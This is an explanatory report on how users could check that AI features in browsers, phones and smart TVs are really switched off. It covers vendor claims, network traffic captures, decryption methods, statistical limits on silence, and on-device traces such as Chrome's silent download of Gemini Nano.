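# How users could verify that an AI feature is truly switched off

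## What "off" can mean and what a check has to show

Since the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022, makers of phones, browsers, televisions and online services have added AI features to their existing products. The features summarise web pages, translate text, suggest replies or answer questions. Many of these products have a setting for turning the features off. Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organisation, publishes a guide to such settings for Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Samsung products, and warns that some features "are impossible to avoid". In this report, a switch is any such setting, whatever it actually does, and the vendor is the company that makes the product and states that the feature is off.

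Someone who switches off an AI feature usually sees a button disappear and has only the vendor's word that anything else has changed. Whether anyone else can check the vendor's claim depends first on where the AI model runs. An on-device feature runs its model on the user's hardware, while a cloud feature sends data to a server. Many products do both. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Privacy Considerations with AI Tools* gives the examples of Apple's Siri and Google's Gemini on Pixel phones, which work on the device when they can and send harder requests to the cloud. Where a single feature runs can also depend on the phone. According to eWeek's *Firefox 155 Expands AI, but Enterprise Controls Still Have Mobile Gaps* (2026), the Firefox browser summarises pages with Apple's own AI system on an iPhone 15 Pro or later, and with a model on Mozilla's servers on other supported devices.

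EFF, an American digital-rights group, suggests disconnecting the device from the internet and then trying the feature. If it still works, it probably runs on the device. This is a good test of where the model runs, but it doesn't show what the feature sends once the device is back online.

### Five claims behind one setting

Firefox makes a convenient example because Mozilla, its vendor, documents its switch in some detail. Version 148, due for release on 24 February 2026 according to Mozilla's *AI controls are coming to Firefox*, added a settings panel with a master switch labelled "Block AI enhancements". A vendor who offers such a switch may be making any or all of these claims:

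1. The feature is hidden: the user sees no button, menu entry or pop-up for it.
2. The feature does not run.
3. Nothing about the user leaves the device because of it.
4. The vendor keeps nothing about the user on its servers and trains no model on it.
5. All of this survives updates.

None of the first four guarantees the others. A hidden feature may still run, since a browser could compute suggestions that it never displays. A feature may also run without sending any data, and a server may immediately delete the data it receives from the device.

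Mozilla claims that a blocked feature is hidden and does not run. In its *Block generative AI features with Firefox AI controls*, "Blocked" means that the user can neither see nor use the feature, and that Firefox removes any on-device models it has already downloaded. The removal is more useful for a check than the missing button, because an on-device feature cannot run without its model weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, and a user can look for that file. The program code that would use the weights stays in the browser, though. The developers of Tor Browser, a privacy-focused browser built on Firefox, went further and removed AI code.

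Vendors often claim that nothing leaves the device while the AI is on. Microsoft made this claim about an AI feature for searching browsing history in its Edge browser, then dropped the feature in June 2026, according to *Microsoft just pulled the plug on Edge's creepy AI history search* (Okemwa, 2026). *How to wipe AI from your life* (Schulz, 2026) recommends that readers who want less AI set their Samsung Galaxy phones to process data only on the device. This setting restricts the cloud functions but leaves the local ones running.

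The claim about servers covers both training on users' data and storing it, which are easy to confuse. Apple states that it does not train its foundation models, the large general models behind its AI features, on users' private data or interactions. That statement covers only training, so a company can honour it and still store a great deal of data. EFF warns of this and reports that, as of August 2026, "temporary" chats are kept for 72 hours on Google's Gemini and 30 days on ChatGPT and Claude.

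"Off" can also mean that a feature stays off after updates. Mozilla promises that AI preferences "stay in place across updates" and that the master switch will also block generative AI features it has yet to release. Schulz describes an iPhone 17 owner who woke to find that an automatic update had brought unwanted AI summaries and predicted replies. The case shows that an update can add AI features overnight, but it isn't evidence that an update reversed a user's choice to turn AI off, because Schulz does not report that the owner had turned anything off beforehand.

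A vendor can also use remote configuration to change settings from its servers without shipping a new version. The release notes in Neowin's *Firefox 148.0 arrives with AI kill switch, drag-and-drop fixes, and more* list a new option to accept remote browser changes without also sending Mozilla telemetry, the automatic reports on how people use the browser. A promise that a switch survives "updates" is worth little unless it also covers remote changes.

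### What counts as AI

Testing these claims requires knowing which features they cover, and vendors and users can honestly disagree about that. Mozilla applies its switch to generative AI, meaning models that produce new content such as summaries and suggested names. The switch doesn't cover "traditional machine learning", which Mozilla describes as systems that classify, rank or personalise. It also doesn't cover features that other companies control, such as search engines and websites, and Mozilla notes that browser extensions can still use outside AI services. Even if the switch works perfectly, a user who takes "Block AI enhancements" to mean that no learned model processes their browsing has misread its scope.

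Even within Mozilla, descriptions of what counts as generative AI differ. Its support article describes page translation as generative AI. Its chief executive, Enzor-DeMeo (2026), in *Trust is earned. Consent is asked. AI skipped both*, calls translation machine learning, contrasts it with features "closer to generative AI", and concedes that AI has "no agreed-upon definition". At launch, Mozilla's controls covered five features: translation, descriptions of images in PDF files, tab grouping, key points in link previews, and a chatbot in the sidebar. By September 2026, eWeek reported, the desktop controls also covered Smart Window, a browsing mode with a built-in assistant, and the Android controls covered voice search. Mozilla had promised to add new features to the controls, but this means "everything off" describes a different set of features in different releases.

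Microsoft's marketing page *AI innovations* presents Edge's scareware blocker as an "AI-powered shield" that uses machine learning to recognise scam pages. Recognising scams is classification, which Mozilla's definition excludes. EFF avoids this disagreement by counting as AI whatever the vendor markets as AI. This seems a reasonable convention for checking a vendor's claim, since it holds companies to their own words, although it would miss a model that the vendor never advertised.

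A less well documented example is a switch for on-device AI in Microsoft's Edge browser. On 22 October 2026, Vivek (2026), in *Microsoft may finally let you turn off some of Edge’s AI*, reported that the new switch was in Edge Canary, an early test version, and that it was unclear exactly what it turned off. Five days later, Windows 11 Forum's *Enable or Disable On-device Generative AI models in Microsoft Edge* said that the switch was under "Copilot and AI" in the settings of version 158 and later, that it was off by default, and that with it off, features that use on-device models "might not work". The ordinary release of Edge was then at version 156, so only test builds had the switch.

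Microsoft (2026) had announced in June that Edge's on-device AI included a small language model, translation, language detection and speech recognition. The phrase "might not work" leaves unclear whether the switch controls all of them. It could also describe a feature that loses its local model and falls back on a cloud server, in which case turning off on-device AI would send more data out. There is no public evidence that Edge does this, but the wording does not rule it out. Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, has its own switches. Pureinfotech's *How to disable every AI feature on Microsoft Edge for Windows 11* describes separate ones for the toolbar button, the new tab page, actions on the user's behalf and browsing with Copilot.

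Few people seem to use these settings. Enzor-DeMeo reports that in the months after Firefox's controls appeared, about 1% of users turned AI off completely and 3% turned off specific features. Enzor-DeMeo concludes that people mainly value having a way out, not that they like AI. The essay doesn't explain how the users were counted. If Mozilla relied on telemetry, the figures miss everyone who disables it, and those people may well be the most likely to disable AI. A user on Mozilla's forum, Mozilla Connect, urged people who block AI to leave telemetry on so that Mozilla would count them. Even if the true share is several times higher, most users don't use the switch and would never notice if it stopped working.

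### "Nothing leaves the device", stated exactly

The claim that nothing about the user leaves the device has a precise form, which computer scientists call noninterference. Let x stand for the private data on the device: files, messages, keystrokes, sound from the microphone. Let Obs(x) stand for everything an outside observer sees while the device holds x. With the switch off, the claim is that

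Obs(x) = Obs(x′) for any two sets of private data x and x′.

Suppose two identical laptops are running Firefox with AI blocked. One user opens a PDF containing a photograph of a beach, and the other opens a PDF containing a medical scan. Both click in the same places at the same times. If an observer can tell from outside which laptop holds the scan, the condition fails.

The condition allows a device to send messages, as long as nothing about them depends on what is on the disk, including their number, size and timing. A browser may check for a new version every morning if the check looks the same whatever the disk contains. But a device that sends an extra packet whenever a diary contains a certain word leaks a fact about the diary, even if the packet is empty.

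What can be observed depends on who is observing. Nearly all devices now encrypt data in transit, so that only the device and the server can read it. Someone who taps the line can see which server the device contacts, when, and roughly how much it sends, while the vendor can also read the content. The vendor is normally the observer that matters for an AI switch, so Obs has to include what the vendor can read after decryption.

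A browser has to send a page's address to fetch the page, and that address is private, so the comparison must hold the user's own requests fixed and vary only the data that the user has not chosen to send. Devices also use random numbers and clocks, which make any two runs differ slightly, so the equality must apply to probabilities, with each possible observation as likely under x as under x′.

Showing that a device violates noninterference takes one pair of data sets and one difference. A tester can plant a canary, a unique made-up string, in a document and look for it in the outgoing data. If it turns up, the claim is false, and no number of clean runs will rescue it. (The tester still has to show that the AI feature was responsible, and not, say, a crash report.)

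Establishing the claim is harder because it covers every pair of data sets. A single kilobyte of text can take 2^8192 values, a number with more than two thousand digits, so nobody can try them all. The claim also covers every moment. Suppose a feature uploads something on one day in a hundred, at random. A tester who records all traffic for 30 days has a 74% chance (0.99^30) of seeing nothing, and would need 299 days to bring that chance below 5%. Real uploads may be harder to catch, because they may happen only in a particular country, with a particular account type or software version, or after an instruction from the server. A recording of Firefox's traffic, such as one tester made with the program Wireshark, covers the sessions in it and supports a guess about similar ones.

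To do better, a checker needs an argument that covers all runs. One option is to analyze the program and show that no path leads from private data to the network. Another is to remove the component's access to the network and to anything that could relay data for it, so that Obs is the same for every x.

Neither helps verify the claim about the vendor's servers. Once data have legitimately arrived there, the user may be unable to tell whether the server deletes or keeps them.

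### Four ways a switch can fail

How demanding a check has to be depends on what might have gone wrong. In the mildest case, the vendor defines "off" narrowly, so the switch works as documented but turns off less than the user supposed. Users can discover this by reading the documentation carefully, and an honest vendor will help. Mozilla's *AIControls*, a reference page for administrators, lists the covered features one by one.

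A second possibility is a bug that makes the software run the feature even though the vendor means it to be off. Ordinary testing can find bugs, and the vendor has reason to welcome the result. Access to the source code, the text that programmers write, helps a great deal, and anyone can read Firefox's. Searchfox, a search tool for that code, displays the file behind the AI controls page, which contains the list of features that Firefox shows before the user confirms the block.

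A feature that was switched off may later be re-enabled without anyone intending harm. An update may reset a preference by accident, or a vendor may decide that an old setting does not cover a new feature. In either case, earlier test results no longer apply. A checker can find out whether the software has changed by computing its hash, a short string derived from a file that almost certainly changes if the file is altered. Two people whose files have the same hash can therefore be confident that they hold the same file. Remote configuration weakens this safeguard because it can change what a program does without changing the program file or its hash. Where a vendor can alter behaviour silently, the check should not depend on the vendor announcing the change.

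A check for deception has to work at every step even if the vendor doesn't cooperate. Software written to deceive may behave correctly when it detects a test, or hide private data inside an encrypted update request. The vendor may also publish harmless source code but ship something else. A device runs a binary, the file of machine instructions that a program called a compiler produces from source code, and few people can read a binary easily. A digital signature doesn't solve this problem. The vendor computes the signature from a file with a secret key, and anyone can verify it with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the key holder approved that exact file, but a dishonest vendor can sign deceptive software.

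An outside tester who finds unexpected traffic often cannot tell whether it comes from a bug or from deception, which is a reason to prefer checs that work even if the vendor is deceptive. If repeated as the software changes, these checks should also catch bugs and re-enabled features. They will not catch a narrow definition of "off", because in that case the software does what the vendor said it would.

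## Watching the network traffic

A user who doubts that a switch really turns off an AI feature can record what the device sends while the feature is on, turn the feature off, and record again. The user needs no help from the vendor and no access to the software, but must control the network the device uses.

A traffic capture is a recording of the data a device sends and receives over a network. The data travels in packets, small chunks that each carry the address of their destination. This address stays readable even when the contents are encrypted. It is a number, but a device normally finds it by looking up the server's name in DNS, the internet's directory, and the capture usually includes that lookup. A tester can therefore often tell that a television exchanged 7 KB with acr-eu-prd.samsungcloud.tv at 9:15, without knowing what the data contained.

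### Recording from outside the device

The most convenient place to record traffic is on the device itself, because a monitoring program there can also note which app opened each connection. But the program can record only the traffic that the operating system passes to it, and the AI feature's vendor may have written the operating system too.

This became a practical problem for Mac users in 2020, when Apple required every third-party firewall on macOS Big Sur to get its information through a new system component. Objective Development, which makes Little Snitch, a firewall that lists a Mac's connections and lets the user block them, describes the consequences in *A hole in the wall*. Before Big Sur's release, the company noticed that a large software update downloaded without the new component reporting any traffic, and it sent Apple a bug report on 1 July. Three months later, it found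 that the App Store, Maps and FaceTime were invisible as well. Apple had deliberately exempted them through a list of services that could bypass any third-party firewall.

Paul (2021), in *macOS 11.2 Network Privacy*, dates the exemption's public release to 12 November 2020 and its removal to 1 February 2021. Wollnik (2021), in *The network is back… in Big Sur*, puts the number of exempt Apple apps at 53. So for almost twelve weeks, a user whose firewall showed no traffic from Maps could not tell whether Maps was sending any. Objective Development accepted that blocking some connections, such as security updates, usually does more harm than good, but saw no reason to hide them. Nothing suggests that Apple wanted to conceal data collection.

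If a tester records a device's traffic from outside the device, software on it can't delete packets from the recording. The tester can connect the device through a computer that acts as its Wi-Fi access point, or use network equipment that copies every packet to a recording computer. Both methods miss data that the device sends by another route. Leith (2026) found in *Poor Privacy Practices Of The Apple App Store* that a firewall at the access point could block some of an iPhone's reports to Apple, but not those sent over a mobile connection. The phone in the experiments had no SIM card at first, and later had one without an active data plan.

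The outside recording does not identify the app responsible for a packet. To find out, a tester can also run a monitor on the device and compare the two records. A packet that appears only in the outside recording is itself a useful finding, because it means the device's monitor did not record all the traffic.

### Comparing on with off

To interpret a recording made with the feature off, the tester first needs a baseline recorded with the feature on and in use. An idle device won't do for the baseline, because a feature that sends data only on request would leave no trace. The tester then repeats exactly the same actions with the feature off and compares the servers contacted, the amounts sent and the timing. Both conditions should be repeated several times in mixed order, because otherwise the effect of a software update on the second day could be mistaken for an effect of the switch.

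The baseline also has to account for traffic unrelated to AI. Mozilla documents many of Firefox's automatic connections, such as checking that a website's security certificate is still valid and fetching news of data breaches from firefox.settings.services.mozilla.com. These connections will appear whether or not the user has blocked AI.

Server names are the easiest thing to compare. *Turning off uninvited AI on corporate devices* (Kaminsky, 2026), a guide from the security company Kaspersky, lists names that administrators can look for. It gives copilot.microsoft.com, bing.com/chat and edgeservices.bing.com for both Windows Copilot and the Copilot sidebar in Edge, so contact with them can't show which one was running. Encryption also hides everything after the slash in a web address, so bing.com/chat appears to an observer only as bing.com, which handles ordinary searches too. Kaminsky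 calls traffic to apple-relay.apple.com and to servers under apple-cloudkit.com "a clear indicator" that Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, is active. However, CloudKit is Apple's general storage service for apps, so the CloudKit name looks like weak evidence on its own.

A stricter comparison includes the kind of data as well as the server that receives it. *DIFFAUDIT* (Figueira, Markopoulou and colleagues, 2024) defines a data flow as a category of data paired with a destination, and lists which flows appear under one condition but not another. It uses more than 440,000 outgoing requests to compare services such as TikTok and Duolingo before and after a user consented and disclosed an age. A flow that should depend on consent but appears without it is a clear finding. The method needs readable traffic, because an encrypted capture shows only the destination.

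### The smart-TV experiment

The best published model for comparing network traffic with a feature on and off comes from research on smart TVs. Many smart TVs have automatic content recognition, which captures the screen at short intervals, reduces each capture to a fingerprint, and sends it to a server that matches it against a library of films, broadcasts and advertisements. The manufacturer can then build a profile of what the household watches. TV makers offer settings to turn the feature off.

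Anselmi, Callejo and colleagues (2024), in *Watching TV with the Second-Party*, tested a Samsung and an LG television in both the UK and the US. They used six viewing scenarios:

- leaving the television on its home page
- watching a broadcast channel through the antenna
- watching the manufacturer's own streaming channels
- using Netflix or YouTube
- showing a laptop or games console over an HDMI cable
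- mirroring the screen of a phone or laptop

Each scenario ran in four phases, one for each combination of logged in or out and tracking accepted or refused, giving 96 combinations of brand, country, scenario and phase. Each television connected through its own server, which acted as the access point and recorded the traffic. Recording began before a remotely controlled plug powered the television on, because devices make most of their DNS lookups in the first few seconds. A scripted hour of viewing followed.

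With tracking accepted and the user logged in, these were the amounts exchanged in an hour in the UK with LG's recognition server and with the Samsung server that the researchers believed received fingerprints:

| Scenario | LG (KB) | Samsung (KB) |
|---|---|---|
| Antenna | 4,759.7 | 440.9 |
| HDMI | 4,296.5 | 204.8 |
| Screen mirroring | 266.2 | 30.3 |
| Home page | 264.7 | none recorded |
| Netflix or YouTube | 264.3 | 8.6 |
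| Manufacturer's channels | 262.8 | 8.5 |

The LG television contacted its server every 15 seconds, with about 20 KB of traffic each time during antenna viewing. The HDMI row shows that recognition continued even when the owner used the television as a plain monitor. In the US, the manufacturers' own channels also produced heavy traffic, about 4,948 KB an hour on the LG. When the researchers refused tracking, contact with all known recognition servers ended on both brands, in both countries and in every scenario.

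Chance or a quiet evening doesn't explain a drop from contact every 15 seconds to none at all, so the settings clearly did something. It is less certain what they did, because Anselmi and colleagues did not decrypt the traffic. They identified recognition servers by looking for "acr" in the names, and no official list exists to check this against. To support their identification, they point out that public blocklists classify these servers as trackers, that the televisions contacted them at regular intervals, and that contact ended after the opt-out.

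The last of these reasons is partly circular. If a server counts as a recognition server because contact stops when the user opts out, a server that kept receiving fingerprints after the opt-out would be less likely to count. A television that switched to sending its fingerprints to a server with a neutral name would have passed the test. The published tables cover only the "acr" servers, so they can't show whether traffic to other servers rose when traffic to these stopped. I think it's unlikely that either brand moved its fingerprints this way, but the experiment doesn't rule it out.

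The researchers also changed eleven settings at once on the LG and six on the Samsung. They name the setting for viewing information as the one that disables recognition. This is plausible, but they did not test that setting separately, so an owner who changes it alone can't be sure from this experiment that recognition is off.

*Testing Smart TV Tracking* (Côté, 2026) reports a larger test, in which the review site RTINGS reset ten televisions, a smart monitor and four streaming devices to factory settings and recorded their traffic with Wireshark. On the Samsung, Sony and LG televisions, turning recognition off made its traffic stop or change dramatically. The Sony's servers had names such as dpn.cid.samba.tv, which don't contain "acr", so the 2024 filter would have found no recognition traffic on that television even with tracking on.

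On the other models, RTINGS could not separate recognition traffic from the rest. A TCL television playing Netflix showed no clear change in server names, volume or timing between the two settings. Côté rightly does not conclude that TCL ignored the setting, since the recognition data may go to servers that also handle updates and accounts. TCL owners therefore have no evidence either way. A manufacturer can make its switch impossible to check from outside, even unintentionally, by sending all data to the same servers.

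### Reading the contents

To find out what a message contains, the tester has to get around TLS, the standard encryption for internet connections. When a device connects to a server, the server presents a certificate, a file that ties its name to an encryption key and carries the signature of an organisation the device trusts. An interception proxy exploits this arrangement with the owner's permission:

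1. The tester adds a certificate authority of their own to the device's list of trusted ones.
2. The device tries to reach a server, and the access point diverts the connection to the proxy.
3. The proxy presents a forged certificate for that server, signed by the tester's authority.
4. The device accepts it and encrypts its data with a key that the proxy knows.
5. The proxy decrypts and records the data, then passes them to the real server over a second encrypted connection.

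Many apps and system programs defeat this with certificate pinning. The developer builds the expected certificate or key into the program, which then rejects any other, even one on the device's trusted list. Pinning protects users from attackers who obtain false certificates, so it isn't a sign of bad faith, but it also stops the device's owner from reading the traffic this way.

Leith found that iPhone system processes rejected the proxy even after the owner had marked its certificate as trusted. Leith got around this by jailbreaking the phone (using a security flaw to remove Apple's restrictions) and injecting code that disabled the certificate checks. This worked on an iPhone 8 with iOS 16.7.11, a model with a flaw in its startup code that Apple cannot fix with an update. Apple's AI features need an iPhone 15 Pro or later, so the phone Leith could jailbreak is too old to have them.

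*The TCF doesn't really A(A)ID* (2026) describes a similar procedure for comparing Android apps' traffic under different consent choices. The researchers started each app through a tool that disables pinning. If an app shut down early, they tried up to two more times before classing it as impossible to analyse. Any such study will lose some apps, and there is no reason to assume that those apps behave like the rest. Deceptive software could also detect a jailbroken phone or a tool that disables pinning, and then send less data.

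Browser traffic is easier to decrypt. Firefox can write the keys of each session to a file, which Wireshark can use to decrypt a recording of the traffic. This method doesn't use a forged certificate, so certificate pinning doesn't block it. A dishonest program could leave out some keys, but the tester would then find connections in the recording that can't be decrypted and would have reason to investigate them.

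Linux Magazine's *Exploring the Firefox AI Kill Switch and Mozilla's Default Behavior* used Wireshark, TLS decryption and controlled tests to examine the "Block AI enhancements" setting in Firefox 148. It tested no other browser. This kind of test has to use each feature with AI allowed, because the features produce different traffic. The sidebar chatbot exchanges messages with an outside company's server, and a decrypted recording will show those messages in full. Translation runs on the device, so the most visible traffic may be the download of a model. If no download appeared after the block, that would show only that Firefox had fetched nothing new. This method cannot detect a feature that runs without sending anything.

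Decrypting traffic can reveal things that a list of servers would miss. In a second study, *Decoding What iOS Location Services Send to Apple*, Leith (2026) examined an iPhone's location setting, which, like an AI switch, is supposed to turn a feature off. With location off, the phone still sent Apple the hardware address of the Wi-Fi access point it was connected to. If Apple knows where that access point is, it can use the address to locate the phone to within tens of metres. Apple's documentation does not mention that the phone sends this address, and someone who saw only the encrypted traffic would have known only that the phone was contacting Apple.

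Even decrypted messages may need further decoding. The location data were in protobuf, a compact format that identifies fields by number instead of name, and Apple does not publish what the numbers mean. Leith asked two AI models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Codex GPT Sol 5.6, to reconstruct the formats from Apple's program files. Most of the reconstructions contained substantial errors that were hard to notice. One silently lost 70% of the values in eight captured messages. Leith had more success asking Claude to write an extraction tool, because the tool could be tested on programs compiled from known formats. This kind of help should make decrypted audits easier, provided that testers check the output.

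### How much silence is enough

The earlier example of a feature that uploads on one day in a hundred assumed a known rate. A tester who has recorded only silence can work backwards to a limit on the rate. Divide the recording into n windows of equal length, and let p be the chance that any one window contains an upload. If the windows are independent, the chance that all of them are silent is

(1 − p)^n.

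A value of p, the chance of an upload per window, remains credible if the chance of n silent windows, (1 − p)^n, is at least 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives the upper limit p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n for large n because ln 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n silent windows, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the chance of an upload per window is below about 3/n.

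If a tester monitors a device for 60 hours and sees no uploads, the 95% upper bound on the chance of an upload in any given hour is about 3/60, or 5%. Over a 720-hour month, that rate would mean 36 uploads. If a device uploads at random once a month on average, the chance of catching an upload in 60 hours is 1 − (1 − 1/720)^60, or about 8%. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 2,160 hours (90 days) with one device, or 60 hours with 36 identical devices whose uploads are independent of each other.

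The same arithmetic applies to the television study. If the researchers ran each combination once, they observed each television for 12 hours with tracking refused. Twelve hours without contact are compatible with a chance of contact as high as 22% an hour. (I used the exact formula here because it is better than 3/n for so small an n.) The experiment is excellent evidence that the contacts every 15 seconds had stopped, but it could easily have missed rare ones.

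The assumption that runs are independent is the most likely to fail, because every run in the study started when the television powered on and ended about an hour later. If a television waited three hours before uploading, repeating one-hour runs would never reveal the upload. Longer sessions would help, as would reconnecting the television after a week offline.

### Hiding data in ordinary traffic

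The calculation also assumes that the tester can recognise an upload. This is less realistic for small uploads, and AI on the device can make an upload very small.

A device with a microphone can send far less data if it turns speech into text before transmitting it. People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, or 9,000 words an hour. At six characters a word, counting the space, that is 54,000 bytes of text, which ordinary compression reduces to about a third, or 18 KB. An hour of audio, compressed for speech at 16 kilobits a second, takes 7,200 KB, which is 400 times as much and should stand out in almost any traffic capture. A device that can also summarise could send a hundred words on the hour's conversation in a few hundred bytes.

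An 18 KB transcript is easy to miss among the routine reports that devices send. With tracking on, the idle LG television exchanged 265 KB an hour with a single server. The variation in traffic matters more than the total. Anselmi and colleagues found that logging in made no material difference, so the gap between logged-in and logged-out runs roughly shows how much traffic varies from hour to hour. A Samsung server whose name suggests that it collects logs exchanged 176.9 KB with the idle television in one UK run and 159.9 KB in the other, a difference of 17 KB, which is nearly the size of the transcript. During antenna viewing, the two runs differed by 66 KB.

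Repeated measurements may reveal the transcript. With the switch off, the tester plays speech to one device and silence to an identical one, then compares their traffic. This is a direct but partial test of noninterference. If the hourly volume has a standard deviation of 30 KB, about 44 hours in each condition would give an 80% chance of detecting an extra 18 KB per hour at the usual 5% significance level. This works against careless software, but a program written to deceive could send fixed-size reports and replace their filler with the transcript, or send it days later.

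Decrypting traffic at the proxy does not always reveal its contents, because a program can encrypt data a second time before sending it. The proxy then records only random-looking bytes, and a search for a canary fails. The owner also cannot always close the connection. According to a comment quoted in *ContentFilterExclusionList Gone in macOS 11.2 Beta 2*, Big Sur on Apple's M1 chip kept an encrypted connection to Apple open whenever someone was logged in, even with all analytics off, and offered no setting to close it. Apple uses the connection for notifications, and there is no evidence that it carries anything improper, but an observer outside the device cannot confirm that it doesn't.

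### What encrypted traffic reveals about AI use

Cloud AI is easier to spot than a hidden transcript, because a conversation with a model produces a distinctive traffic pattern. Nguyen, Kempiak and colleagues (2026), in *MINT*, recorded nearly 10,000 sessions with AI services and found four stages in a single exchange. The device and server set up the connection, the device uploads the prompt, almost no traffic flows while the model processes it, and then the response arrives in bursts. The pattern of bursts was much the same over cable, Wi-Fi and 5G. A tester can turn off an AI feature, repeat the actions that used to trigger it, and look for this sequence.

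Packet sizes and timing can reveal what an encrypted conversation is about. Many services send a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, as the model writes it. Encryption hides each token but largely preserves its length, so an observer can estimate token lengths from packet sizes. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) summarises several attacks that use such clues. In one, Weiss and colleagues reconstructed 27% of an assistant's responses and inferred the topic of 53%. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes classifiers trained on packet sizes and timing to recognise whether a conversation concerned a chosen sensitive topic, and tests them on 28 models. The attack assumes an observer who can only watch the traffic, such as an internet provider or someone on the same café Wi-Fi.

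Classifiers can also identify the software behind the traffic. AgentPrint, the method in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025), recognises which AI agent produced the recorded traffic, with an F1 score of 0.866, where 1 means no missed cases and no false alarms. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) measures how much such attacks reveal, using a dataset of 60,000 conversations and 2,838 runs of several agents working together.

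These attacks threaten the privacy of people who use AI, but they can also modestly help someone verify that they aren't using it. *Detecting Shadow AI* notes that the approach requires a recording point on the network and classifiers trained for each agent and provider, and that it gives a probability without identifying the program or user responsible. A match would justify a closer look at the device. The lack of a match is weaker evidence that the feature is off, partly because providers have begun to disguise packet sizes with padding. *NetEcho* (2025) reports that Cloudflare pads all its AI traffic, while OpenAI and others pad only their web chatbots. The classifiers are also trained on traffic from conversations and working agents, so they may not distinguish an ordinary backup from an app that uploads a document at night for a server to summarise and shows the user nothing.

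## Inspecting the device itself

An AI feature that runs without sending anything still leaves traces inside the machine, even though it won't show up in a traffic capture. The model's weights take up space on the disk, the computer loads them into memory, and a processor does the arithmetic. A feature that listens or watches also has to use the microphone or camera.

### Files, memory and processors

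A model's weights are the easiest trace to find, because they are large and stay on the disk after the model stops running. Camden (2025), in *Checking storage use*, asked developers how much storage the AI models in Google's Chrome browser take up. Thomas Steiner replied with the folder for Gemini Nano, the small language model that Chrome runs on users' computers, and said he had simply searched the browser's files for anything over 1 GB. That search can miss smaller models, such as Chrome's translation models, which were in a different folder.

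Finding a model's weights on the device shows that a feature could run, but not that it has run. Not finding them doesn't prove that it can't, because the feature may use another company's model, as Firefox does when it summarises pages on a recent iPhone.

Other traces show what the computer is doing at a given moment:

| Trace | How to read it | Who supplies the reading |
|---|---|---|
| Weights on disk | File search | Operating system, or a second one started from a USB stick |
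| Files a program has open | Process Explorer (Windows), lsof (macOS, Linux) | Operating system |
| Memory in use | Task Manager (Windows), Activity Monitor (macOS) | Operating system |
| Load on the graphics or neural processor | Task Manager (Windows), powermetrics (macOS) | Operating system and the chip's driver |
| Electricity used | Plug-in power meter | The meter |

A neural processor is a chip, or part of one, built for the arithmetic of AI models. A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the computer normally reads nearly all the model's weights from memory. Writing a 100-token summary with a 4 GB model therefore means reading roughly 400 GB. If the laptop's memory delivers 100 GB a second, that takes at least four seconds of heavy work, which should be easy to see on a processor graph that updates every second. A small model that only sorts pages into safe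 and suspicious may finish in a few milliseconds and barely show on the graph.

Heavy processor load doesn't prove that an AI model is running, since games and video calls use the same processors. The list of open files is more specific. If the graphics processor becomes busy whenever the tester opens a long article, and a browser process has the model's weights file open at the time, the model is probably running. As with network traffic, the tester should compare these readings with the feature on and off, and log them, because a feature can run while the user is away.

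A tester with administrator rights can copy a program's memory and search it for a canary planted in a document. A match in the process that runs the model would show that the document had reached that process. Finding no match is weaker evidence, because the program may have converted the text into tokens, which it stores as numbers.

Nearly all of these readings come from the operating system. Someone checking Chrome on a Mac can reasonably trust them, since Apple has no obvious reason to hide what Google's browser does. They are weaker evidence for Edge on Windows or Chrome on a Chromebook, where the same company makes the browser and the operating system. An operating system maker can give its own software special treatment, as Apple did in 2020 when it exempted its own apps from Mac firewalls.

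Testers can partly get around this. If the tester starts the computer from a USB stick with a different operating system, the original one isn't running and can't hide files. But the tester needs the disk's encryption key, and phones rarely allow starting from another system. To read memory independently, the tester can run the operating system in a virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the real computer can inspect, but software can often detect that it is in one. Chrome also doesn't download Gemini Nano onto hardware it considers too weak, so in a virtual machine without a good graphics processor, the model could be missing even if the switch doesn't work.

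A power meter at the wall socket doesn't depend on the laptop's software. It can show that an apparently idle laptop started running a heavy workload at three in the morning, but not what that workload was.

### How Gemini Nano reached an untouched Chrome profile

In early May 2026, Alexander Hanff, a Swedish computer scientist and lawyer, reported that Chrome was putting a 4 GB file on people's computers without asking. The file, weights.bin, contains the weights of Gemini Nano, a model Chrome uses to help users write, detect scams and suggest tab groups, among other things. His That Privacy Guy article, *Google Chrome silently installs a 4 GB AI model on your device*, reconstructs how the file arrived on one Mac.

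Hanff had created a new Chrome profile, a separate set of the browser's user data, for an automated privacy audit of 100 websites. A script loaded each page, waited five minutes, and moved on to the next. Nobody used the keyboard or mouse in that profile. During a clean-up on 29 April, Hanff noticed that it contained 4 GB of model weights, and searched the Mac's records for their origin. These gave the following sequence, in local time:

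1. On 20 April, Google's updater fetched a 7 MB control file that tells Chrome where to find the weights.
2. On 23 April, Hanff created the profile.
3. On 24 April at 16:38:54, Chrome created a folder for the model.
4. At 16:47:22, Chrome unpacked the weights into a temporary folder, at the same time as a security update.
5. At 16:53:22, the weights moved to their final place, and Chrome registered four smaller models that work alongside Gemini Nano.

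The last three steps took 14 minutes and 28 seconds. Hanff took their times from a log in which macOS records the creation, changing and deletion of files. The log is good evidence because macOS writes it and Google has no control over it. It gives the names of files but not of the programs that changed them. Hanff attributed the changes to Chrome because the temporary folder's name began with Chrome's own identifier. That inference is sound unless someone was trying to frame Google. The times are less reliable to the second, because the log's format doesn't normally include a time for each event. Analysts estimate it from the log file that contains the event, and each of Hanff's three times comes from a different log file. An error of a minute or two wouldn't affect the argument.

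Chrome's own files agree with the macOS log. One of them, Local State, listed the same model version as the folder on the disk. It also recorded that Chrome had measured the Mac's graphics memory, given its hardware a performance class, and tried once to validate the model. Hanff concludes that Chrome ran the model. If so, it was probably testing that the model worked, since no user had given it a task. A burst of processor activity soon after a download may therefore be a validation test and not the feature in use.

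Chrome's files also listed a feature called OnDeviceModelBackgroundDownload as enabled. This helps with the weakest part of Hanff's case, which is what triggered the download. According to Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025), Chrome first downloads the model when a website or other program asks to use it. In a fresh profile with scam detection active, a site can also trigger the download just by checking whether the model is available. No person was using the profile, but it was visiting websites for the audit, and one of those sites could have started the download.

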